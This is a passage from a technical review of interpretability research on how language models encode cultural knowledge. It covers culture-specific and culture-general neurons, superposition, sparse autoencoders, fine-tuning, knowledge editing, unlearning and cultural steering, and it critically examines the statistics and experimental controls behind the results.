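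Yamamoto and colleagues call neurons that store cultural facts "knowledge-level concepts" and neurons that mark which culture is in play "meta-level control signals", or switches. If an MLP layer is viewed as a memory, both would be ordinary neurons with a key and a value. A switch's key would match almost any text about Mexico, and its value would mark the text as Mexican for later layers. A neuron that stores a fact would have a narrower key, such as Mexico together with breakfast, and a value that makes certain dishes more likely.

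They expect neurons that store cultural facts and neurons that indicate which culture is relevant to have different attribution scores on individual questions. If the model must identify the culture as Mexican to answer any question about Mexico, a neuron that indicates Mexican culture should have a positive score on most of those questions. A neuron that stores a few facts should have positive scores only on questions where those facts matter. They also consider neurons tied to a topic such as food, which should score high mainly on questions about that topic.

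### Scores on single questions

To test this, Yamamoto and colleagues plotted the scores of several neurons in gemma-3-12b-it on the BLEnD questions about food, sport and working life. They kept only questions where the model gave the right answer a probability above 0.5.

| Neuron | Location | Questions with a positive score | Where the high scores are |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest-scoring culture-general | attention query, layer 15 | 29% | many topics and countries |
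| middle-scoring culture-general | MLP gate, layer 15 | 20–30% | many topics and countries |
| lowest-scoring culture-general | MLP gate, layer 13 | 20–30% | many topics and countries |
| highest-scoring Iran-specific | MLP gate, layer 8 | 38% of Iranian questions | Iran and Azerbaijan |
| highest-scoring South Korea-specific | MLP gate, layer 13 | not given | South and North Korea |

None of the published shares is close to "most questions". Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the culture-general neurons hold many kinds of concepts and are not switches. They conclude the same, a little more cautiously, about the culture-specific neurons.

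The three neurons in the plots have high scores for many countries. CULNIG could in principle select a neuron as culture-general because of a single country, but that did not happen with these three. If the share of questions that each one helps with is typical, about 1,600 to 2,400 of the 8,087 culture-general neurons help with a given question, and the set varies from question to question.

But "storing a fact" doesn't describe the Iranian neuron well either. The question set used for the plots has roughly 790 questions about each place. Even if only half of the Iranian ones passed the probability cutoff, the neuron has positive scores on about 150 of them. BLEnD items come in up to five versions, so these cover at least 30 different questions about Iranian food, sport and work. A neuron that helps with so many questions probably carries something broader than a fact. Its high scores for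 Azerbaijan could come from customs the two countries share or from a signal for the region.

### Could a switch have the same scores?

The step from these scores to "not switches" is weak, for several reasons.

CULNIG's CountryRC filter discards neurons that help a model keep track of which country a passage is about. This should remove the most obvious neurons that tell the model which culture is in play, such as one that signals "this is Iran", before the test begins. In gemma-3-12b-it, the filter removed only about 72 of the culture-general candidates, but a model might need only a few neurons to signal the culture.

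A switch also needn't affect every answer. In *The Culture Within*, three models chose between two ways of behaving in a scenario. They were right 70 to 78 percent of the time without knowing the country, and naming it raised this by only 6 to 11 percentage points. So the country's name, which is all a switch could pass on, changed the outcome for a minority of the questions. The name should matter more in BLEnD, where the wrong options are answers from other places, but the model would still pick the same answer to many Iranian questions without it.

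The model may also have many switches that do the same job. Suppose 50 neurons signal that a question is about Iran, and the later layers need only ten of them. One can write the score of any one of these neurons on question $q$ as

$$s_q \approx n_q\,(c_q + \varepsilon_q)$$

where $n_q$ is the neuron's value, $c_q$ is the effect of the Iran signal on the answer, and $\varepsilon_q$ is the effect of everything else the neuron does. With 40 neurons to spare, $c_q$ is close to zero, and the sign of the score depends on $\varepsilon_q$, which can be positive for one question and negative for the next. This explanation works less well for the top-ranked neurons, because they must have large scores on at least some questions.

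A neuron with several unrelated roles would also look like the ones in the plots. It might respond to Korean side dishes, football clubs and office hours, so its high scores would be scattered across topics and countries. Yamamoto and colleagues' phrase "various kinds of concepts" would describe what it encodes, but it would have little to do with culture itself.

The top culture-general neuron scored zero or less on 71 percent of the questions, which is puzzling. CULNIG takes the highest score at any token, so a score of zero or less means that none of the 60 or so tokens in a BLEnD item has a positive score. If the signs varied freely from token to token, this would almost never happen.

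Rounding could be the cause. The gradients shrink toward zero as the model becomes more certain of its answer. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. If the researchers computed the probabilities in this format, every neuron would score zero on every question that the model answers with near certainty. The share of positive scores would then mostly measure how often the model is not quite certain. This would also explain why the highest, middle and lowest culture-general neurons have such similar shares. Calculating the share for a few random neurons would show whether 29 percent is low, high or typical.

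Swapping neuron values between questions would be a better test of the two hypotheses. Researchers could run the model on a question about snacks in Spain, but give the culture neurons the values they have on a question about sport in Mexico. If the neurons signal which culture a question is about, the model should tend to choose the Mexican snack. If they store facts about Mexican sport, the answer might get worse, but there would be no reason to expect a Mexican snack. BLEnD uses the same question templates for every country, so suitable pairs already exist.

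The wrong answers from the existing masking runs might also help distinguish the two explanations. A model that can no longer identify the country should give the answer for its default culture, while a model that has lost a fact could pick any of the wrong options.

### Signs of a country signal

Models have default cultural norms to fall back on. In *The Culture Within*, when models were not told the country, their advice matched the norms of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

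The researchers also measured how far naming a country moved the model's internal vector just before it answered. Naming the United States moved it least in all three models, which suggests that the United States was already their default. Across the 75 countries, naming a country tended to help more when it moved the vector further, with correlations of 0.56 in Llama, 0.49 in Gemma and 0.65 in Qwen.

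The models carry information about which country is in play, and this information is related to how good their answers are. It is unclear whether the neurons that CULNIG finds help carry it, but their location is consistent with this. In gemma-3-12b-it, almost half of the culture-general neurons are in layer 7 and layers 9 to 14. In the Gemma model of the same size in *The Culture Within*, the country began to affect how the model was about to handle a stated norm only around layers 18 to 22. The neurons could therefore be preparing information about the country that the model uses a few layers later, but they could equally be looking up facts that it uses later.

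### Do facts and values share neurons?

Yamamoto and colleagues also looked at whether the neurons that help with everyday facts help with etiquette and values. They compared the sets they had found with BLEnD and with NormAd. In the NormAd search, the control version of each story left the country's name blank. The next table shows how masking all or part of each set affected gemma-3-12b-it. The NormAd scores come from the half of the stories not used in the search.

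| Neurons masked | Number | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | WorldValuesBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 64.2 | 78.1 | 55.4 | 64.1 |
| found with BLEnD | 8,087 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 50.7 | 58.5 |
| found with NormAd | 7,989 | 47.4 | 68.4 | 49.7 | 60.1 |
| found with both | 1,347 | 55.2 | 73.7 | 54.1 | 62.6 |
| found only with BLEnD | 6,740 | 51.4 | 68.9 | 51.1 | 62.3 |
| found only with NormAd | 6,642 | 62.2 | 74.4 | 50.5 | 63.0 |
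| found with either | 14,729 | 34.7 | 57.2 | 47.1 | 54.5 |

Masking the neurons found only with BLEnD lowered scores on both NormAd and WorldValuesBench, which is the main evidence that knowledge and values can be in the same neurons.

Masking the neurons found with both tests removed 23 percent of the model's margin over guessing on BLEnD but only 6 percent on NormAd, although one would expect these neurons to matter for both. The NormAd loss is 1.3 points, hardly more than the 1 point that masking 8,087 random neurons took off this model's score on the full NormAd test. Masking the neurons found only with NormAd removed 22 percent of the margin on NormAd and 5 percent on BLEnD.

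So the model seems to have some neurons that matter for etiquette but hardly at all for everyday facts. Yamamoto and colleagues attribute this set's small effect on the other tests to noise, because the NormAd search used 5,048 items on a narrow subject, compared with 12,701 from BLEnD. Noise could well have added useless neurons to the set, but it doesn't explain why masking the set hurt etiquette almost as much as masking everything found with NormAd.

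Neurons that store facts could also explain the losses that extend from factual questions to etiquette questions, because etiquette questions require facts too, such as what an empty plate means in Egypt. WorldValuesBench likewise tests knowledge as well as values, because a model scores well on it by predicting what most people in a country answered.

A neuron that acts as a switch, telling the model which country is in play, would help on tests of snacks, table manners and survey answers, because all of these tests depend on the country. Losses across these different kinds of question are therefore no evidence that the neurons store concepts rather than act as switches, and if anything they slightly favor switches.

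### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The single neuron may be the wrong unit for this question. Many researchers think models represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap, which is called superposition. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) explains that superposition makes it unclear whether an active neuron reflects the concept of interest or interference from something else.

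Two neurons are enough to show the idea. Suppose a tiny model has to represent three things, the Iranian new year, chess and tax law, with the patterns

$$(1,\ 0) \qquad (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The patterns point in three evenly spaced directions. When a text concerns only one of the three subjects, the pattern identifies which one, even though the first neuron is part of all three patterns. If we zero that neuron, the new year pattern becomes $(0, 0)$ and disappears. The chess pattern becomes $(0,\ 0.87)$, which keeps only three-quarters of its strength along the original direction, and the tax law pattern weakens by the same amount. A search like CULNIG could correctly find that the neuron matters for Iran, but masking it would also weaken the patterns for chess and tax law.

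A sparse autoencoder is a small, separately trained network that tries to recover the original patterns. It takes a vector $h$ from one layer of the model, converts it into a much longer list of numbers $a$, called features, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$a = f(W h + b) \qquad\qquad h \approx \sum_i a_i\, d_i + b'$$

Here $W$, $b$, $b'$ and the directions $d_i$ are learned, and $f$ sets most features to zero. Training rewards the network for rebuilding $h$ accurately with only a few active features, while the language model stays unchanged. In the example, an autoencoder with three features could learn the three patterns as its directions, and each feature would then stand for one subject. Researchers work out what a feature represents by finding the inputs that activate it most, or by changing the vector along its direction and observing the effect, as *Navigating the Concept Space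 of Language Models* (2026) describes.

Real autoencoders have tens or hundreds of thousands of features, of which perhaps a few hundred are active at once. It is still an assumption that each feature comes closer than a neuron to having a single meaning. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) calls this a "motivating hypothesis".

Zou and colleagues used features of this kind to study culture. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* inspired their score for how specific a feature is to a culture. In that paper, Deng, Wan and colleagues introduced a measure of how closely a feature is tied to a single language, and found that some features are strongly tied to one.

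Removing Zou and colleagues' ten culture-related directions lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on cultural questions by about as many points as masking 8,087 neurons lowered gemma-3-12b-it's score on BLEnD. The models and questions differ, and the number of directions isn't comparable to the number of neurons. A direction at one layer is a combination of thousands of numbers, and removing it deletes whatever all the earlier layers have added along it.

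Even so, ten directions can hardly hold the separate answers to a large set of questions. They seem more likely to carry something many of the questions need, such as the country or the fact that the question concerns customs. That would make them closer to switches than to stored facts, although a broad direction that helps the model recall any kind of fact would have the same effect.

Sparse features also have problems. When the autoencoders in *The Culture Within* reconstructed the vectors of Llama and Gemma, the error at almost every layer was larger than the differences between scenarios. The features may therefore be missing some of the information that distinguishes one custom from another. In MLP layers, they may also be only slightly more interpretable than ordinary neurons, if the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* is right.

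### Having knowledge and using it

A model can answer wrongly after masking even when it still has both the fact and the signal that leads to it. Neither hypothesis allows for this, because each explains a wrong answer by the loss of one or the other.

In one CultureLens scenario, a guest hands a wrapped birthday present to the host in Indonesia, where people usually don't open gifts straight away. The model advises the host. One version of the prompt also includes a false norm, that people open gifts immediately. With only the country named, 58 percent of Llama's answers, 63 percent of Gemma's and 75 percent of Qwen's matched the real norm, as judged by two other models. With the false norm added, the figures fell to 18, 16 and 43 percent.

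To find out whether the models had lost the knowledge or overridden it, the researchers used attention knockout, which stops the answer's tokens from receiving information from the tokens of the false norm. They tested 400 scenarios each in Llama and Gemma, and split the results by whether the model had given the right advice when told only the country. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the real norm.

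| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Right from the country alone** (235 and 272 scenarios) | | |
| false norm in the prompt, nothing blocked | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| false norm blocked in layers 12–15 (Llama) or 18–23 (Gemma) | 66.0 | 73.2 |
| false norm blocked in all layers | 88.9 | 85.7 |
| **Wrong from the country alone** (165 and 128 scenarios) | | |
| false norm in the prompt, nothing blocked | 7.3 | 7.0 |
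| false norm blocked in layers 12–15 (Llama) or 18–23 (Gemma) | 20.0 | 28.9 |
| false norm blocked in all layers | 13.9 | 25.8 |

Qwen's design doesn't allow attention knockout in most layers, so the researchers instead overwrote the vectors at the positions of the false norm. In the scenarios Qwen had answered correctly from the country alone, this raised its accuracy from 53 to 93 percent.

*The Culture Within* concludes that the models keep their knowledge and the false norm overrides it. That is surely correct, though part of it was never in doubt, since a prompt can't delete anything from a model's weights. The recovery to nearly 90 percent when the norm is blocked in every layer is also about what one would expect. Blocking it leaves the model with more or less the prompt that named only the country, and the first group consists of scenarios where the model had answered that prompt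 correctly. The more informative result is that blocking the norm in just four layers of Llama, or six of Gemma, produced most of the recovery.

The wording around the false norm also greatly affected the answers, even though the models had the same knowledge each time. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, only 5 to 8 percent of answers matched the real norm across the three models. When the user added "I am not sure this is right", the share was 43 percent for Llama, 60 percent for Gemma and 91 percent for Qwen.

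Naming the country didn't help the models follow the real norm either. Llama followed it in 28 percent of its answers when the prompt gave the false norm without a country, and in 18 percent when the prompt also named the country. The researchers suggest that the country's name makes the false norm more credible by attaching it to a real place, though they note that the two prompts also differ in length and wording. If they are right, a signal that correctly identifies the country can still lead to the wrong answer.

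The same experiments show the risk of naming neurons or features after the texts that activate them. One sparse feature in Qwen apparently reflects that the model is about to go against the prompt, whether the prompt is right or wrong. It could be mistaken for a detector of false norms, because it was active in 60 percent of scenarios with a false norm but only 19 percent of those with a true one. However, it was also active in 65 percent of the answers that departed from a true norm, compared with 17 percent of those that followed one. A neuron with high scores for Iran and Azerbaijan could be just as easy to mislabel.

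Giving the model more hints could show whether it still has usable knowledge after its culture neurons are masked. Suppose masking Mexico's neurons makes a model miss a question about Mexican snacks. If those neurons mainly signal the country, adding the name of a Mexican city or a few solved questions about Mexico might restore the answer through other neurons. The hints shouldn't help much if the masked neurons store the fact itself.

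A model's knowledge of a culture can also have little relation to its behavior when the prompt contains no false information. In *AdaCultureSafe*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,800 descriptions of customs in 22 countries and tested seven models on each custom. Five multiple-choice questions measured the model's knowledge of the custom, and five offensive prompts measured whether it would still write about the custom respectfully. For most models and countries, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero.

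Kang and colleagues also compared activity inside the models and found that, in the layers most relevant to the tasks, activity related to respectful behavior was more similar across cultures than activity related to knowledge. They infer that models learn facts about each culture separately during their main training, and later learn politeness as a general rule. This fits the NormAd results, where some neurons mattered for etiquette but not for everyday facts. The comparison is limited, though, because refusing an offensive request is a different skill from knowing etiquette, such as when to open a present.

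The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama-3.1-8B answered 88 percent of the questions about Afghanistan and 87 percent of those about China correctly, so it must have answered at least four of the five questions correctly for most customs. With so little variation in knowledge across customs, a real link between knowledge and respectful behavior would be hard to detect.

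## Does knowing where the neurons are help when a model is trained or steered?

Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others. Yamamoto and colleagues tested whether knowing where the culture-general neurons are could help protect cultural knowledge during such training. They trained gemma-3-12b-it on QNLI or MRPC, two of the comparison tasks, and updated only about 10 percent of its parameters in each run. In some runs they updated the modules with the most culture-general neurons, MLP layers 7 and 9 to 14 ("culture-rich" below), and in others they updated modules with none ("culture-free").

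Each run had 600 steps, with 16 examples per step. The effect on BLEnD and CulturalBench depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters.

| Learning rate | Culture-rich modules updated | Culture-free modules updated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | almost no change in cultural scores | almost no change |
| 0.00003 | cultural scores fell | little change |
| 0.00005 | cultural scores fell early in training | cultural scores fell as training went on |

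The score on the trained task usually improved whichever modules Yamamoto and colleagues updated, although updating the culture-rich modules did not always improve the QNLI score. They conclude that choosing modules by their roles makes training safer. The clearest support comes from one model trained on two tasks at the middle learning rate. At the lowest rate, the choice of modules hardly mattered, so someone who can train more slowly may not need to know where the neurons are.

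### Is it the neurons or the layers?

The two groups of modules differ in much more than their culture-general neurons. The culture-rich group consists of seven MLP layers in the shallow to middle part of the model. The culture-free group is mostly attention modules, many of them very deep, plus MLP layers 41 and 43. An MLP layer has 3.75 times as many parameters as an attention module, but attention makes up roughly 70 percent of the culture-free group's parameters.

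If the shallow to middle MLP layers hold much of the model's knowledge, cultural and otherwise, training them could damage all of it. QNLI and MRPC can't detect such damage, but questions about chemistry or astronomy would.

Most of what Yamamoto and colleagues trained in the culture-rich layers was not culture-general anyway. These seven layers have 107,520 gate neurons, of which 3,880 are culture-general, so the share is

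$$\frac{3{,}880}{107{,}520} \approx 3.6\%$$

A matched comparison would stay inside these layers. Researchers could freeze the 3,880 culture-general neurons, along with the weights that feed them and carry their output, and train everything else in the seven layers. In a second run they would freeze 3,880 other neurons instead, with the same number in each layer and similar typical values. Both runs should continue until the model does equally well on QNLI. If cultural scores held up better in the first run, the locations of the neurons would be useful. If they fell equally in both, the original result was probably about layers. (Frozen neurons would still receive altered inputs from the trained ones around them, so the protection could be incomplete even if the neurons matter.)

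Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They trained Mistral-7B on tasks such as arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on general science questions. One run updated only the 800 components that mattered most for the new task, and another updated 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP. Both runs did better than training the whole model, but updating the most important components had no substantial advantage over updating random ones, so the benefit seems to have come from training fewer parameters.

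Their explanation is that the important components change during training, so a map made beforehand goes out of date. The components changed much more in attention modules than in MLP layers. Culture-general neurons are mostly in MLP layers, so a map of them may stay accurate for longer.

### Does locating a fact help to change it?

Yamamoto and colleagues also suggest that future work could use the culture-rich modules for knowledge editing, which means changing a model's weights so that it gives a different answer about a particular fact. However, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing where a fact seems to be stored is almost no help in choosing where to edit it.

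They located facts with causal tracing. The researcher adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer completes it correctly. Copying the normal values of a few neighboring layers back into the noisy run then shows how much of the answer returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

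In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be one half.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. At the layer normally used for editing, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent. Edits succeeded at almost every layer except the last, so little variation was left for a fact's location to explain. But tracing also added little with weaker editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, where it explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation.

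Information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing a fact and editing it are separate problems. They got the same result when they located facts by setting values to zero, which is close to the masking that Yamamoto and colleagues use. Masking can therefore find neurons that a model needs for cultural questions without finding the best place to correct its answers.

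Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that whether locating a fact helps depends on how one locates it. They confirmed that choosing components only by their effect on the final answer often works no better than updating the whole model. But updating only the MLP layers that appear to look up facts worked much better. To find these layers for facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors, and picked the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly.

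They then changed the sport that three models associated with particular athletes. On multiple-choice questions about the new sport, edits to the lookup layers beat all the others by more than 40 percentage points. They also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Retraining brought back as much as 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers.

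CULNIG, like the methods that did poorly in this comparison, scores neurons by their effect on the answer. It could favor neurons that extract an answer over neurons that supply it. But its neurons are mostly in shallow to middle MLP layers, where one might expect fact lookup, so the two approaches could select some of the same layers. Applying Guo and colleagues' procedure to BLEnD questions would show how much their selections overlap.

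The later evidence is mixed. *CLUE* (2025) reported that unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a model, preserved other abilities better when they first located the relevant neurons. A year later, the same researchers were more skeptical in *Navigating by Old Maps*. When they removed hazardous biological knowledge from a model, it answered 73.6 percent of the biology questions wrongly if they updated located components and 71.6 percent if they updated matched random ones. Its accuracy on general science questions was 45.7 and 44.1 percent, respectively. Locating the components improved both results slightly, but most of the effect didn't depend on it.

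In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts in models themselves so that they would know where each one was stored. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the phone numbers, email addresses and other details of invented people, and let each group's data change only that group's own 5 percent of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the planted details but mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method removed the details far more reliably when it was restricted to the correct weights.

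So a correct location is very useful, at least for facts planted this way. Nobody has a correct map of cultural knowledge in an ordinary model to compare CULNIG's neurons with. Boglioni and colleagues point out that comparing two attribution methods would only show whether they agree.

### Steering with cultural features

Instead of changing the weights, one can change a model's internal vectors while it writes, which is called steering. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, did this with features from sparse autoencoders. They ran 4,334 statements about the customs of 22 countries through three models and calculated the mutual information between each feature and the country:

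$$I(A;C) = \sum_{a,c} P(a,c)\,\log\frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)\,P(c)}$$

Here $a$ is the feature's activation and $c$ is the country. The result is zero if the activation gives no information about which country a statement describes, and it grows as the activation becomes more informative.

This measure can favor features that several countries share, whereas CAPE and ConAct penalize sharing. If every country has the same number of statements, a feature that is active for all statements about one country and no others has a mutual information of 0.27 bits. One that is active for all statements about four countries has 0.68 bits, because it splits the 22 countries more evenly. Khanuja and colleagues found many regional features, such as one for olives and olive oil shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand shared several, some of which respond to places in China.

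They then averaged the selected features over each country's statements to get a profile $p_c$. To steer toward a country, they subtracted the average profile of the other 21, converted the difference into a vector $v_c$ with the autoencoder, and added it to the model's internal vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_c$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. The tests used creative prompts, such as a request for a short story about a boy and his kite, and two language models as judges. In Gemma-2-9B, responses steered without naming the country were judged more faithful to the culture than responses to a prompt that began "I am from" and the country's name in 48 percent of comparisons, and less faithful in 24 percent. Their cultural details were judged rarer in 53 percent and less rare in 17 percent. Adding steering to the prompt that named the country raised the win rates to 55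 percent for faithfulness and 59 percent for rarity.

The effect of steering on faithfulness varied by country. For Thailand, steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost three. For Egypt, it won five and lost 11, but when the prompt also named Egypt, it won 13 and lost five. The model may have contained more information about Egypt than it could use until the prompt named the country.

These figures may overstate the benefit of steering. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues set the steering strength at the lowest value they found that outscored the prompt naming the country. If they chose it using the same prompts as in the final comparison, the comparison favored steering. The judges may also have rewarded exaggeration. In one test, the model was steered toward India, given a prompt that also named India, and asked to review an imaginary gadget. It described a divine flute "from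 the house of Lord Krishna", and the response received 8 out of 10 for faithfulness. Khanuja and colleagues warn that too much steering could produce caricatures.

Steering toward one country also moved the output toward its neighbors. Steering toward Japan, for example, made responses more similar to the profiles of South Korea and China. This looks like the effect of Mexico's neurons on Spain, but part of it follows from the method. If $\mu$ is the average profile of all 22 countries, the difference used for steering simplifies to

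$$p_c - \frac{1}{21}\sum_{k \neq c} p_k = \frac{22}{21}\,(p_c - \mu)$$

Khanuja and colleagues measured similarity by comparing each response with the same $p_c - \mu$. If Japan and South Korea share many features, their directions are close, and text that moves toward one will usually move toward the other. The result therefore confirms that the two countries share features, but it doesn't show that a reader would find anything Korean in the text. One could test whether readers do by asking judges to guess the country without telling them the target.

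### Side effects on related cultures

If related cultures share neurons, a change aimed at one may alter the other. The masking experiments already measure this effect for pruning, which removes neurons permanently. Deleting a gate neuron's weights has the same result as holding it at zero, so pruning the Mexico-specific neurons from the six models should lower their scores on Spain as masking did. It is still uncertain whether Spain loses points because it is related to Mexico, but the drop matters whatever its cause to someone who wants the pruned model to work in Spain.

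Editing changes what neurons contribute instead of removing them, so its side effects could be quite different from those of masking. The closest evidence comes from studies of topics other than culture. Hase and colleagues checked whether changing a fact about one subject, such as Paris, also changed answers about similar ones, such as Marseille. Guo and colleagues ran the same kind of check and found slightly fewer unwanted changes when they edited the lookup layers.

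Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied how much a model's knowledge of biology shared weights with its other knowledge. They trained six small models on English Wikipedia and directed what each model learned from biology articles into a small set of weights, for a different portion of the training in each. They then made each model unlearn biology. Under two unlearning methods, the models that kept biology most separate lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated model for the same amount of biology forgotten. Under a third method, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error.

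Performance fell more in medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, than in the other subjects. This is partly because the unlearning methods trained the models to retain unrelated knowledge, but not knowledge of these subjects. By analogy, someone who edits a model's knowledge of Mexico should include questions about Spain in the material the model is trained to retain, not only questions about distant countries or general abilities.

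BLEnD would make it easy to measure such side effects for cultures, because it has the same questions for every place. Researchers could change a model's answer about preschool snacks in Mexico, then ask the same question about Spain, and about South Korea as a comparison. A change in the answer about Spain could be an improvement, though, if the edit corrects a mistake about a custom that Mexico and Spain share.
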